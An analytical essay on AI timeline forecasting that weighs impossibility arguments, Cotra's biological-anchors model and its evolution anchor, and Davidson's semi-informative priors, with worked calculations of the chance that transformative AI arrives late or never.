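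The proof is 17 million lines long and written in Lean, a programming language for writing proofs that computers can check. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) reports that the Lean and Mathlib communities certified it the next day. Dozens of people compiled the code, and two independent tools confirmed that the theorem it proves is exactly the Riemann hypothesis as stated in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematical library. Several proof checkers written in different programming languages also accepted the proof.

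These results refute the practical prediction that computers, lacking human insight, would be unable to settle deep mathematical questions. Several forecasts about the difficulty of such questions also failed. Williams (2026), in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*, reports that the mathematician Terence Tao had recently speculated that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050. Superforecasters had given a 10% chance that anyone would solve another Millennium problem by the end of 2026. Experts can evidently overestimate by decades how long a problem will take to solve.

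The Lean proof of the Riemann hypothesis doesn't refute Lucas's argument, because Lucas never predicted that machines would fail at problems like this one. Since the hypothesis can be proved in Lean, it isn't a Gödel sentence for Lean's logic, and a machine that follows rules can find such a proof. But the proof does make the supposed gap between minds and machines look unimportant in practice. De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, describe the standard view that any valid proof a mathematician writes can in principle be converted into a formal one. If that is right, computers can in principle produce formal versions of every proof that mathematicians publish, whatever they may be unable to do with Gödel sentences.

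Two of the checkers used in the verification come with a formal proof that they cannot accept a false proof, but that guarantee depends on set theory, the usual foundation of mathematics. People who rely on the guarantee trust set theory without having proved it consistent from within, and a machine can work from the same assumption.

De Toffoli and Duede make a different complaint, that a proof should give people understanding and that this one does not. Mathematicians have said much the same. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes Kevin Buzzard as saying, "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." The certificate also cannot show whether Claude understands the theorem. Neither people's understanding nor Claude's has much bearing on when transformative AI arrives. If an AI designed a cheap and reliable fusion reactor, the reactor would supply electricity even if no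 one, including the AI, understood why the design worked.

The evidence against Landgrebe and Smith is weaker. A computer can check whether a proof is valid without testing anything in the outside world, but there is no comparable check for running a hospital. Williams notes that the ability to solve hard mathematical problems may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. Claude also had help from a person. Torres (2026) reports in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that Alpöge guided Claude over months, whereas most of OpenAI's October results came from a single prompt each. But Alpöge says that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line", so the human contribution seems to have mattered less towards the end.

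### Breakthroughs that may still be missing

Many sceptics think that human-level AI requires ideas nobody has had yet, not that it is impossible. Ord takes this possibility seriously. In Wiblin's interview, he pointed out that AI keeps mastering benchmarks, but nobody knows whether one more layer of capability remains or ten. AI research may also depend on rare creative ideas, like the idea of building networks of simple connected units, and Ord had not seen AI produce one. If scaling has not delivered extremely powerful AI by the early or mid-2030s, Ord would take that as a sign that something more is missing.

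A simple calculation shows how much the number of missing ideas matters. Suppose that researchers must make a series of breakthroughs one after another, and that each takes 20 years on average, with a constant hazard of 5% a year. The chance that they are still short of the last one at the end of 2100 depends on how many they need:

| Breakthroughs needed | Chance that at least one is still missing at the end of 2100 |
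|---|---|
| 1 | 2.5% |
| 3 | 29% |
| 5 | 69% |
| 10 | 99.5% |

The late-or-never share can therefore be almost anything, depending on a number that nobody knows. Because the hazard is constant, the never-share is zero in every row unless something stops the research. A sceptic who argues from "breakthroughs are missing" to "never" also needs a reason to think that at least one of them is unattainable. The human brain is evidence against this, since evolution produced general intelligence without researchers.

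The table's pace of 20 years per breakthrough is too slow if AI can supply some of the missing ideas, and the mathematical results of 2026 bear on whether it can. In March, Tao said that a proof of the Riemann hypothesis would almost certainly need a new type of mathematics or a new connection between separate areas. The proof now exists, but it is so long and rough that, as Williams writes, nobody can yet tell whether it contains ideas that will be useful elsewhere. Before the proof, Ord doubted whether AI could invent new concepts, and that question remains open.

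### From an argument to a probability

An impossibility argument adds to the never-share only if its premises are true and its conclusion rules out transformative AI. Its contribution is therefore a product:

contribution to the never-share = P(premises true) × P(transformative AI impossible, given that the premises are true)

Someone who gives Landgrebe and Smith's premises a 10% chance of being true, and thinks there is a 20% chance that every form of transformative AI is impossible if they are, should add 2 percentage points to their probability that transformative AI never arrives. Adding the full 10 points would confuse human-level AI with transformative AI. The table applies the same calculation to all three arguments, using credences that a forecaster might have held at the start of 2026. These credences are illustrative and do not come from a survey.

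| Argument | Credence in premises | Chance that transformative AI is then impossible | Contribution to the never-share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucas and Penrose | 5% | 1% | 0.05 points |
| Landgrebe and Smith | 10% | 20% | 2 points |
| Van Rooij and colleagues | 10% | 5% | 0.5 points |

The 10% for van Rooij and colleagues applies to their claim that human behaviour is intractable to learn. Their published proof deserves a lower figure. The 5% beside it is low because AI can learn in other ways. If the three possibilities are independent, they combine to about 2.5%. If several of the arguments tend to be true together, the total is smaller, because the forecaster would otherwise count the same cases more than once.

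A forecaster can use Bayes' rule to update their credence in Landgrebe and Smith's premises. Suppose they think the year's mathematical results had a 30% chance of occurring if the premises are true and a 60% chance if they are false. Their credence in the premises then falls from 10% to (0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.60), or about 5%, and the premises' contribution to the probability that transformative AI never arrives falls from 2 percentage points to about 1. The results might also lower the 20% chance that it never arrives if the premises are true, since they are evidence that AI can do valuable scientific work even if it cannot equal a human mind.

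These figures are low compared with the replies to Müller and Bostrom's questionnaire, which imply an average probability of "never" between 4% and 18%. To reach 18% from a single argument, a person would need about 60% credence in its premises and a 30% chance that the premises, if true, rule out transformative AI. None of the three arguments is strong enough to justify that. A forecaster may reserve a few percentage points for obstacles nobody has thought of, but those points express general uncertainty, and neither Gödel's theorems nor complexity theory supports them.

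An argument for impossibility can also raise the chance of late arrival. The forecaster's original credence in Landgrebe and Smith's premises was 10%, with a 20% chance that the premises, if true, make transformative AI impossible. If the forecaster also gives a 40% chance that they instead put us in one of the "hard" worlds of the first worked example, which had a 69% chance of no arrival by the end of 2100, this possibility accounts for 10% × 40% × 69%, or about 2.8 points of the late-or-never share, compared with 2 points from impossibility. A forecaster whose "hard" worlds already include this case would count it twice by adding these points.

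## Compute models and the evolution anchor

*Forecasting TAI with biological anchors* (Cotra, 2020) estimates how much computation it would take to develop transformative AI and when a developer could afford it. It measures computation in FLOP, where one FLOP is a single arithmetic operation by a computer. The forecast became very influential. In a survey cited in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report* (Ahuja and Schmidt, 2023), it was the second most common source that people relied on for their timelines, after their own reasoning.

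### Computation required and computation affordable

The calculation has three steps:

1. Estimate how many FLOP it would take to train a transformative model with the algorithms of 2020. A transformative model is a single trained AI whose many copies would together amount to transformative AI.
2. For each later year, estimate how many FLOP the best-funded project can buy, and how far better algorithms have reduced the requirement.
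3. Calculate the chance that the project can buy as much as it needs in that year.

The first step is the hardest, because nobody had trained such a model. Cotra took the human brain as proof that general intelligence is possible and derived six estimates, called anchors, from biology. Three of them use the same formula:

training FLOP = F × H × D

F is the computation the model performs per second of experience. Cotra put the brain at about 10^15 FLOP per second and the model at ten times that. D is the number of training examples, about 10^13 for a neural network of this size. H is the effective horizon, the number of seconds of experience needed to tell whether a change to the model has helped. The horizon is about a second for predicting the next word, but might be years for learning to run a company. Cotra found everything from one second to several years plausible and called H the biggest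 source of uncertainty. With a horizon of 32 seconds, the formula gives 3×10^30 FLOP. Cotra's full calculation, which uses a range for each factor, has a median of about 10^31 FLOP.

| Anchor | Basis | Median FLOP with 2020 algorithms | Median FLOP by 2100 | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lifetime | A brain's computation from birth to age 32, times about 1,000 | 10^28 | 10^26 | 5% |
| Short horizon | Brain-sized network, H around 32 seconds | 10^31 | 3×10^29 | 20% |
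| Genome | As many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes | 3×10^33 | 3×10^30 | 10% |
| Medium horizon | Brain-sized network, H around 9 hours | 3×10^34 | 3×10^31 | 30% |
| Long horizon | Brain-sized network, H around a year | 10^38 | 10^34 | 15% |
| Evolution | All animal nervous systems since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10^36 | 10% |
| None of these | The requirement exceeds every anchor | | | 10% |

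Each weight is Cotra's probability that the anchor describes the least compute-intensive way to train a transformative model. The remaining 10% is her probability that all six anchors are too low.

Cotra estimated how much compute a project can afford by multiplying the FLOP a dollar buys by the dollars someone would spend on one training run. According to a summary by the research organisation Epoch AI, the model gives about an 8% chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47% by 2050 and 78% by 2100, which leaves a 22% chance that it arrives after 2100 or never.

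### How evolution comes to 10^41 FLOP

The evolution anchor assumes that engineers' methods of search are no more efficient than natural selection. Training a transformative model would then take as much computation as all animal nervous systems performed on the way to humans. Cotra multiplied three rough figures:

- The first neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, or roughly 10^16 seconds.
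- About 10^21 ancestors were alive at any time. Cotra based this on nematodes, tiny worms whose present population biologists put between 10^20 and 10^22.
- Each ancestor computed about as much as a nematode, 10^4 FLOP per second. The best-studied species has some 7,500 synapses.

10^16 seconds × 10^21 animals × 10^4 FLOP per second = 10^41 FLOP

The anchor treats the average ancestor as a worm, since small animals probably filled the seas throughout the period. Today's seven billion humans, at 10^15 FLOP per second each, perform about 7×10^24 FLOP per second, nearly as much as the nematodes' 10^25, but large human populations have existed for only a tiny part of the period. Cotra had not investigated these figures closely, and gave the anchor a spread of several orders of magnitude (factors of ten) around its median, extending further below it than above.

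Cotra gave a 10% chance that even this much computation would be too little. She thought 25% was defensible but could not see how anyone would defend 50%. One reason was AlphaStar, a system that played the strategy game StarCraft. Its training run, one of the largest of 2019, used about 10^23 FLOP. Evolution, at 10^25 FLOP per second, performed that much in a hundredth of a second. If training were as inefficient as evolution, AlphaStar should have been no more capable than the first jellyfish-like animals. Another reason was that natural selection wastes computation. Population size depends on the food supply, regardless of what size would be best for the search, and an animal's survival is a noisy test of its intelligence.

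### Where the model's 22% comes from

Cotra's report assumes that transformative AI won't arrive this century if the requirement exceeds every anchor, so the reserve supplies 10 of the 22 points. The other 12 cover cases where one of the anchors is right but nobody can afford the training run by 2100. The evolution anchor has a weight of only 10%, so at least two of those 12 points must come from the high-compute ends of the other anchors. Cotra's spreadsheet can also shrink the reserve over time to allow for a breakthrough that makes an intractable problem feasible. If the reserve fell to 3% by 2100, unaffordable training runs would account for 19 of the 22 points.

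Slow growth is not what makes the anchors unaffordable. From AlphaStar's 10^23 FLOP to the evolution anchor's 10^41 is a gap of 18 orders of magnitude. What has to grow is effective compute, which is training computation multiplied by the gains from better algorithms. Scott Alexander (2026), in *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, compares the growth that Cotra's model implied, about 3.6 times a year, with a later estimate of 10.7 times. The time to close the gap is 18 divided by the base-10 logarithm of the yearly growth:

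- At 3.6 times a year, 18 / 0.556 = 32 years, which gives 2052.
- At 10.7 times a year, 18 / 1.029 = 17.5 years, which gives 2037 or 2038.

Even the slower rate would reach the most expensive anchor almost half a century before 2100. The model has a substantial late share beyond its reserve only because Cotra assumed that growth would run into limits:

| Factor | Level in 2025 | Pace at first | Limit | Room to grow, in orders of magnitude |
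|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computation per dollar | 4×10^17 FLOP | Doubles every 2.5 years | 10^24 FLOP | 6.4 |
| Spending on one training run | $1 billion | Doubles every 2 years | 1% of the largest economy's GDP, or about $2.2 trillion in 2100 | 3.3 |
| Algorithms, for the evolution anchor | 10^41 FLOP needed | Requirement halves every 2 years | 10^36 FLOP needed | 5.0 |

The $2.2 trillion assumes an American economy of $21 trillion in 2020 that grows by 3% a year. A billion dollars in 2025 buys 4×10^26 FLOP, which is 14.4 orders of magnitude short of the evolution anchor. If all three factors kept their early pace, they would close that gap around 2059. With the limits, their combined growth by 2100 is 14.7 orders of magnitude, which is barely enough to close it. The largest project in 2100 could buy about 2×10^36 FLOP, and the median requirement would be 10^36. About half of the evolution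 anchor's probability therefore falls after 2100, which accounts for roughly 5 of the 12 points. The other 7 come from cases where an anchor with a lower median, mostly the long-horizon or medium-horizon one, turns out to need far more compute than that median.

Small changes to the limits can therefore change the late share greatly. Alexander recounts an objection by the blogger Nostalgebraist that Cotra's elaborate model mostly repackages one assumption, that chips keep getting cheaper. The figures above support this. If a dollar bought no more computation in 2100 than in 2025, a $2.2 trillion run would provide about 9×10^29 FLOP. Four anchors, with a combined weight of 65%, have 2100 medians above that. At least half of that weight would fall after 2100, and with the reserve the late-or-never share would exceed 42%.

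Slower growth can have the same effect as a lower limit. Hadshar's *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* reran the model with figures from a 2022 forecasting tournament. The median superforecaster's answers implied that spending on the largest training run would double every 8.4 years and that the price of computation would halve every 4.1 years. With those inputs, the chance that someone can afford a transformative model by 2100 falls to 60%, with a range of 31% to 71%, so the late-or-never share rises to 40%. Slow growth in spending made the most difference, but the superforecasters underestimated spending. They expected the largest run by the end of 2024 to cost $35 million, and developers had already spent more by 2023.

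The superforecasters thought transformation far less likely than the model implied when run with their inputs. They gave a median chance of 3% that world output would grow by more than 15% in any year up to 2100. This is a demanding test of transformation, since growth during the Industrial Revolution was much slower. Their answers were also inconsistent, because they gave a higher chance, 3.75%, of such growth by 2070.

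Cotra thought that the model overstated the chance of early arrival and understated the chance of arrival later in the century. In the near term, regulation or other bottlenecks could delay a project that had enough computation. Over many decades, researchers would probably find ways to build transformative AI that don't rely on scaling up the methods of 2020. This second point suggests that 22% is too high, but the model also leaves out wars, bans and other events that could stop the research altogether.

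### Objections to the evolution anchor

Ahuja and Schmidt collected the published criticisms of the evolution anchor and the estimated size of each. The last column converts each size into years, assuming growth of 3.6 times a year without limit.

| Objection | Revised requirement | Change in date |
|---|---|---|
| Evolution also needed an environment, simulated as in a video game or weather model | Still about 10^41 FLOP | None |
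| The environment must be simulated atom by atom | 10^60 FLOP | 34 years later |
| Everything that the Earth's energy could have computed might count | 10^45 FLOP | 7 years later |
| Evolution on Earth may have been lucky | Up to 10^47 FLOP | Up to 11 years later |
| Living things compute far less efficiently than physics allows | 2×10^40 FLOP | 1 year earlier |
| Engineers can search better than evolution | Lower, by an unknown amount | Earlier |

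Cotra counted only computation inside nervous systems, but animals evolved in a world where their behaviour had consequences. Simulating that world could take very little compute or far more than Cotra's whole estimate, depending on how detailed it has to be. Nuño Sempere calculated that running the hardware for the game Minecraft, or for a model of the Earth's atmosphere, for a billion years would add at most about 4×10^29 FLOP, which is negligible next to Cotra's 10^41. Simulating every atom would take at least 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 20 hours trying to work out what level of detail would be enough and could not improve on Sempere's figures.

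The survivorship objection comes from Carl Shulman and Nick Bostrom's *How Hard Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012). Anyone who asks how intelligence evolved must live on a planet where it did, however rarely that happens. If evolution produces intelligence on only one Earth-like planet in a million, 10^41 FLOP is the compute for one lucky run, and an engineer who repeated the process might need a million attempts, or 10^47 FLOP. Shulman and Bostrom thought the evolutionary argument could still hold, wholly or in part, depending on disputed questions about how to reason from one's own existence.

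Ege Erdil tried to quantify the luck, starting from a model by the economist Robin Hanson in which a civilisation that spreads through space arises on about one planet in 10^20. Erdil concluded that the correction to the anchor is at most six orders of magnitude. The correction is much smaller than 20 orders of magnitude because one long search usually achieves more than many short ones that use the same total compute. Erdil also gave a reason to make no correction. In Hanson's model, the improbable steps are hundreds of millions of years apart, and the last was probably about 300 million years ago. The abilities that distinguish human intelligence appeared within the past 10 million years, so they were probably not among the improbable steps.

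Erdil's other estimate starts from the energy that the Earth receives from the Sun. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, so a fixed supply of energy limits how much computation is possible. After roughly allowing for inefficiency and for energy that life never used, Erdil arrived at 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt replaced these allowances with the rate at which a human body turns energy into computation, which gave about 2×10^40 FLOP. They consider this a generous upper bound, since most organisms are less efficient. However, the bound covers only the computation that living things performed, and simulating a natural process on a computer can take more energy than the process itself.

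None of these objections changes the model's 22% late share by much, because the evolution anchor has only a tenth of the weight and about half of that weight already falls after 2100. A requirement of 10^47 FLOP would push most of the other half past 2100, adding at most 5 points. The energy-based figure would remove less than one point. Marius Hobbhahn, who thinks evolutionary search is very inefficient, proposed cutting the anchor's weight to 3%, which would remove at most 3 or 4 points. If growth had no limits, even the atom-by-atom simulation would become affordable around 2086.

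Two other objections apply to the whole method. Jennifer Lin suggested that transformative AI may need an approach more efficient than deep learning (the training of large neural networks), and that the necessary breakthroughs could take much longer than 30 years. Anyone who agrees would have reason to increase the 10% reserve. Eliezer Yudkowsky also expected new approaches, but thought they would arrive well before the 2050s and make the whole calculation irrelevant.

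### What has happened since 2020

*Draft report on AI timelines* (2020), the post in which Cotra released the report, described the report's estimates as "very much in flux." In August 2022 Cotra moved the median for transformative AI from 2050 to 2040. Among other changes, Cotra raised the estimate of how much computation a dollar would buy in 2025 almost tenfold, to 3.8×10^18 FLOP, because chips had improved, large companies paid less for them and developers were using them more efficiently. Starting from a higher level means reaching a limit sooner but doesn't raise the limit, so this change makes the median earlier but hardly affects the chance of arrival after 2100.

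According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), later models kept Cotra's way of setting the compute requirement and added a feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. In Tom Davidson's model, this loop moved the median forecast from 2053 to 2043.

In a February 2026 retrospective, Alexander examined why even those dates came to look too late, drawing on John Crox's 2025 comparison of the forecasts with Epoch AI's data. Cotra had predicted spending and chip prices fairly well but had badly underestimated algorithmic progress. Better algorithms were making training about 3 times as efficient each year, while Cotra had forecast about 1.3 times. Cotra's main evidence was a study of image classifiers, in which the computation needed to match a 2012 system had halved every 16 months. Cotra then assumed slower progress for transformative AI, reasoning that researchers can't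 directly optimise for a system that nobody has built. Later research found that algorithms improve much faster on difficult tasks at the frontier than on easy ones such as matching the 2012 system. When Crox put the newer figures into Davidson's model, it gave a date of 2030 for AGI.

The retrospective is mainly about the median, but its evidence also bears on the efficiency limits behind the late share. Cotra capped the gain from better algorithms by 2100 at about 100-fold for the lifetime and short-horizon anchors, and about 1,000-fold for the genome and medium-horizon ones. If efficiency grew threefold every year from 2020 to the end of 2026, the total gain was about 730-fold, which passed the first limit and almost reached the second in six years. Some of the measured gains may not carry over to a transformative model, which was Cotra's original reason for caution. Even so, limits this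 low are hard to defend now, and higher ones would reduce the 12 points that come from unaffordable anchors.

*Contra Alexander's Half Defence of Bio Anchors* (2026) objects that this is too lenient, because the hard part was estimating how much computation AGI needs, and Cotra got that seriously wrong. Alexander thinks the choice of anchors mattered little because the high and low ones cancel out. The model's estimates barely change if one keeps only the anchor for a brain-sized network with a horizon of hours to days. That is a good defence of the median but not of the late share, where high and low anchors can't cancel. Dropping the evolution anchor, the long-horizon anchor and the reserve would remove most of the 22%.

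### What the anchor can still support

The estimate that transformative AI will need 10^41 FLOP now looks much too high. If effective compute grew 10.7-fold a year from 2020 to the end of 2026, the largest training runs have reached the equivalent of about 1.5×10^29 FLOP with 2020 algorithms. Evolution performed that much computation in about four hours. AI at this level has already proved the Riemann hypothesis, so training is many orders of magnitude more efficient than natural selection for at least some difficult intellectual work. Cotra made the same argument from AlphaStar, but the evidence is now much stronger.

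The anchor is more useful as an upper bound. In *"Biological anchors" is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, Karnofsky accepts most of the criticisms he has heard of the method and still finds it useful for this purpose. If evolution, a blind process, produced human intelligence with a finite amount of computation, a deliberate search with the same resources should be able to as well. This is a reason to assign a low probability to transformative AI being impossible.

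But the bound applies only to a search like evolution, with suitable environments and perhaps many attempts. It doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained on text and checkable problems will keep improving until it is transformative. Someone who expects today's methods to level off can accept the 10^41 figure and still expect a long wait, because nobody is preparing to rerun evolution.

The model gives a 22% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never if we keep Cotra's reserve and all of the limits. The chance falls to 10% if we keep the reserve but raise the limits until every anchor is affordable by 2100. Both figures depend on the reserve, which Cotra set by judgement rather than calculation.

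Progress since 2020 is a reason to lower the reserve, because scaling up existing methods has worked better than most people expected. Suppose this progress was twice as likely if one of the anchors is right as it was if all of them are too low. By Bayes' rule, the reserve then falls from 10% to about 5%, and the range becomes roughly 5% to 18%. Effective compute has also passed the lifetime anchor's median of 10^28 FLOP without producing transformative AI, so that anchor is probably wrong. Removing it and rescaling the other weights would have a smaller effect in the other direction, raising the original 22% to about 23%.

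The model's calculation stops in 2100, so it doesn't show how much of each figure belongs to "late" and how much to "never". If the computation an anchor requires is slightly too expensive in 2100, it might become affordable in 2110 if the limits loosen, or never if they are permanent. The reserve likewise combines problems that need a little more than 10^41 FLOP with problems that no amount of computation would solve.

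## Base rates from past research efforts

One can also forecast AGI without looking at any AI system. In *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines* (2021), Tom Davidson, then at Open Philanthropy, worked out what someone should believe about AGI if they had been isolated since 1956, when the field of AI began. Each year, this person learns only how many people work on AI, how much computation they use and whether they have built AGI yet. Davidson's definition of AGI also requires that the programs cost no more than people doing the same work.

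Davidson's summary, *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, puts the probability of AGI by 2100 at 5% to 35%, with a central estimate of about 20%. That leaves about an 80% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never, roughly four times the chance Cotra's model gives. Davidson offers the estimate as a starting point, to be revised using other evidence.

### Deriving the rule

The method extends a problem posed by the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace, who asked how likely the sun is to rise tomorrow if all we know is that it has risen on each of the past N days. He assumed that it has the same unknown chance *p* of rising each day, and that every value of *p* between 0 and 1 is equally likely at the start. The answer is (N + 1)/(N + 2).

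Given the 64 years from 1957 to 2020 without AGI, Laplace's rule gives a 1/66 chance of success in 2021 and a 45% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. But in 1956 the same rule would have given AGI a 50% chance of arriving in the first year and a 91% chance of arriving within ten, even though research projects this ambitious hardly ever succeed so fast.

Davidson's remedy is to make small values of *p* more likely from the start. If the chance of success in the first year is 1/N, the simplest starting distribution is:

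f(p) = (N − 1)(1 − p)^(N − 2)

Setting N = 2 recovers Laplace's assumption. For any given *p*, a year fails with probability 1 − p, so by Bayes' rule each failed year multiplies the distribution by (1 − p). After *n* failed years it has the same form as before, with N + n in place of N. Therefore:

chance of success in the next year = 1/(N + n)

Davidson's central choice for N is 300. After 64 failed years, the yearly chance is 1/364. The chance of 80 more failures, from 2021 to the end of 2100, is:

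363/364 × 364/365 × … × 442/443 = 363/443 ≈ 82%

This 82% is high mainly because Davidson assumed that AGI would be hard before counting any failures. Someone who started with 1/300 in 1956 would already have put the chance of no AGI in the next 80 years at 299/379, or 79%. The 64 years of failure that followed raise that chance by only three points.

The starting date also matters less than one might expect. Counting from 2000, around when a brain's worth of computing power first became affordable, gives an 80% chance that transformative AI arrives after 2100 or never. One could instead count from 5000 BC, on the grounds that people have been trying to automate their work since civilisation began. If we weight each year by its technological progress, the period before 1956 adds the equivalent of about 139 failed years, and the chance rises to 86%.

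Under this rule, the chance that AGI never arrives is zero, because the yearly chances fall too slowly for their sum to be finite. But the wait can be very long: as seen from 1956, there is a 6% chance that it exceeds 5,000 years. Davidson also considers counting failures double, which makes the yearly chance 1/(300 + 2n). This raises the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never only to 85%, but it raises the chance of a wait longer than 5,000 years to 17%.

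### Where 1/300 comes from

Davidson chose the first-year chance by comparing AGI with four reference classes, which are groups of past or present efforts that resemble it in some way.

| Reference class | Evidence | First-year chance it suggests | Davidson's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambitious technology that an established scientific field is trying to build | 11 past successes, with a median time of 75 years | At least 1/3000; cautiously 1/300, optimistically 1/50 | Most |
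| Technology that transforms work and society | The Neolithic and Industrial Revolutions | At most 1/130 | Some |
| Other transformative technologies that people were working on in 2020 | Ten such efforts, with less than one success expected every 20 years | At most 1/100 | Little |
| Notable mathematical conjectures | How often mathematicians settle them | About 1/170 | Least |

The first class includes some very fast successes. Physicists did not know of the strong nuclear force in 1930, and by 1945 they had built an atomic bomb. But a list of successes leaves out the fields that failed. Davidson's cautious estimate allows for this by assuming only a 25% chance of success within a century, which corresponds to 1/300.

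Davidson assumes that a transformation is more likely in years with more technological progress, which makes the modern rate far higher than the ancient one. Averaging two transformations over 10,000 years would instead give a constant yearly chance of about 1/5,000. A limitation of the mathematical rate is that it describes a period when people did the mathematics, and AI has since settled several famous conjectures within a single year.

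The choice of reference classes is debatable. Reviewers suggested comparing AGI with ancient ambitions such as immortality, teleportation and turning lead into gold, which would imply a much lower chance of success, although their list also included flying to the moon, which people have done. Davidson prefers a first-year chance between 1/1000 and 1/100. These two values give a 93% and a 67% chance, respectively, that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. That difference is much larger than any produced by changing the starting date.

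### Counting researchers and computation instead of years

A year in which thousands of people work on AI should count for more than a year in which a few dozen do, so Davidson tried a version in which each 1% increase in the total number of researcher-years (years of work by one researcher) has the same unknown chance of producing AGI. This allows for diminishing returns, because an additional researcher-year is a smaller percentage increase when the total is larger.

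To keep the versions comparable, Davidson assumed that the original yearly rule suits a field growing at a typical rate, about 4.3% a year. AI research was growing at about 11%, so each calendar year counts as roughly two and a half ordinary ones. This raises the chance of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 8%, but has much less effect on the rest of the century. If growth falls back to 4.3% after 2036, as Davidson assumes, the chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never is about 79%, compared with 82% when counting years. Faster growth adds future attempts, but it also means that more attempts have already failed.

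A third version counts percentage increases in the computation used for the largest training run. To convert these into research effort, Davidson used an OpenAI study of image recognition. Over seven years, better algorithms cut the computation needed for a given result 44-fold, while the total number of researcher-years roughly doubled. One doubling of research was therefore worth about five and a half doublings of computation. Davidson also tried using biological anchors like Cotra's to set the chance of success. Across these variants, the central estimate for the chance of AGI by 2036 was 15%.

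AGI probably requires several achievements, but all three versions treat AI research as a series of separate attempts, any of which could produce AGI outright. When Davidson tested models that required up to 100 achievements, keeping the chance of AGI in the first century fixed, the probability of AGI by 2036 rose from 4.2% to at most 6.9%. The change is small because the models don't specify how many achievements are still outstanding. If we knew that several were, and that they were independent of each other, the late-or-never share would be much higher. Even with Laplace's optimistic starting point for each achievement, it would be 83% with three outstanding and 95% with five.

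### The weight on "impossible"

Davidson combined the models by giving each an initial weight and then updating the weights on the fact that no one had built AGI by 2020. A model that made AGI likely by then loses weight. For example, if models with first-year chances of 1/10, 1/100 and 1/1000 start with equal weight, they end up with about 7%, 36% and 56% of the total.

The same method can include the possibility that AGI is impossible. If its initial weight is *w*, then after *n* failed years it is:

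w / (w + (1 − w) × S), where S = (N − 1)/(N − 1 + n)

S is the chance of *n* failures in a row if AGI is possible. If AGI is impossible, failure is certain, so each further failed year raises the probability that it is impossible. With N = 300, an initial 20% probability of impossibility rises to 23% by 2020 and would reach 27% by the end of 2100 if the failures continued. The rise is slow because, with a 1/300 chance of success a year, a long run of failures is unsurprising even if AGI is possible.

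| First-year chance if AGI is possible | Late-or-never share with no weight on "impossible" | Weight on "impossible" in 2020, starting from 20% | Late-or-never share including it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/1000 | 93% | 21% | 94% |
| 1/300 | 82% | 23% | 86% |
| 1/100 | 67% | 29% | 77% |
| 1/10 | 48% | 67% | 83% |

The last row describes someone who expected AGI to be easy if it was possible at all. The long failure to build it would push this person strongly towards believing it is impossible, leaving them with a higher late-or-never share than someone who started at 1/100. Davidson considers such a large update implausible and takes it as a reason to avoid first-year chances above 1/20.

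The central estimate starts with a 30% weight on each of the three ways of counting and 10% on "impossible". Counting only years, with the same 10% on "impossible", would give an 84% chance that AGI arrives after 2100 or never. Including the other two ways of counting lowers that to about 80%. The lowest estimate for AGI by 2100 is 5%, which assumes a first-year chance of 1/1000, puts 20% on "impossible" and gives no weight to computation. The highest is 35%, which assumes a first-year chance of 1/100 and mostly starts counting in 2000 or later.

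Most of the 80% is therefore the chance that AGI arrives after 2100. The chance that it never arrives is little more than the 10% that Davidson chose by intuition, so the method provides almost no independent evidence about whether AGI will ever arrive.

### Karnofsky's synthesis

Karnofsky used Davidson's result as one of several inputs to his 2021 forecast, which gave transformative AI about a two-thirds chance of arriving by 2100. He read the expert survey of the time as giving roughly 70% by 2100 and Cotra's model as giving roughly 80%, compared with Davidson's 20%. These figures imply chances of 30%, 20% and 80% that it arrives after 2100 or never, which average 43%. Karnofsky's own figure of about one third is closer to the first two. He gave no formula, but putting about 15% of the weight on Davidson's base rate and splitting the rest equally would produce the same result.

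In *Forecasting transformative AI*, Karnofsky treats a base rate as a burden of proof rather than an average. Someone who says their startup will be the next Google, for example, has to explain what makes it different from all the startups that failed. Karnofsky concluded that Davidson's 20% places a burden on anyone who expects transformative AI this century, but not an enormous one.

Other starting points can give a lower initial probability. If people launch a civilisation that spreads across the galaxy within the next 100,000 years, the chance that they do so in a randomly chosen century is only about 1 in 1,000. Karnofsky replies that this century is not a random one, since the world economy has grown more in the past two centuries than in all earlier history. His reply is fair, and launching such a civilisation is also a far more specific event than the arrival of transformative AI,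 so a base rate for research efforts is more relevant here.

### How strong the other evidence has to be

The main objection to Davidson's method is that it leaves out the best evidence. Davidson notes that nobody would use base rates to estimate the next iPhone's release date if Apple had already announced it, and accepts that some people consider the excluded evidence about AI systems the most important.

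Events since 2020 make the objection stronger. The rule counts every year without AGI as a failure, however much AI improved that year. By the end of 2026 there have been 70 failed years, and the simple rule gives a 17% chance of AGI by 2100, down from 18% at the end of 2020, even though AI improved most during those six years. In 2021 Davidson listed running a company and conducting scientific research among the tasks that AI was not close to doing well, and saw this as a reason to lower the near-term estimates. AI now does a growing share of the research at the leading laboratories, so the same kind of evidence is now a reason to raise them.

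Bayes' rule shows how strong such evidence must be to outweigh the prior. A late-or-never share of 80% means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of late or never. A share of 10% means odds of 1 to 9. To get from one to the other, the odds must shrink by a factor of:

(80/20) ÷ (10/90) = 4 × 9 = 36

This factor is the likelihood ratio. The evidence must be 36 times as probable if AGI arrives by 2100 as it is if AGI arrives later or never. For example, AI as capable as today's might have had a 72% chance of existing by now in the first case and a 2% chance in the second.

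The second figure is hard to estimate, and the answer is sensitive to it. If it is 5% instead of 2%, the ratio falls to about 14 and the late-or-never share is 22%. One argument for a low figure is that, in Davidson's model, 67 of the 82 percentage points that the simple rule gives fall after 2200. If AGI were still more than 170 years away, it would be surprising for AI to have settled several famous conjectures already. The argument for a higher figure is that progress could be fast at first and then stall well short of AGI.

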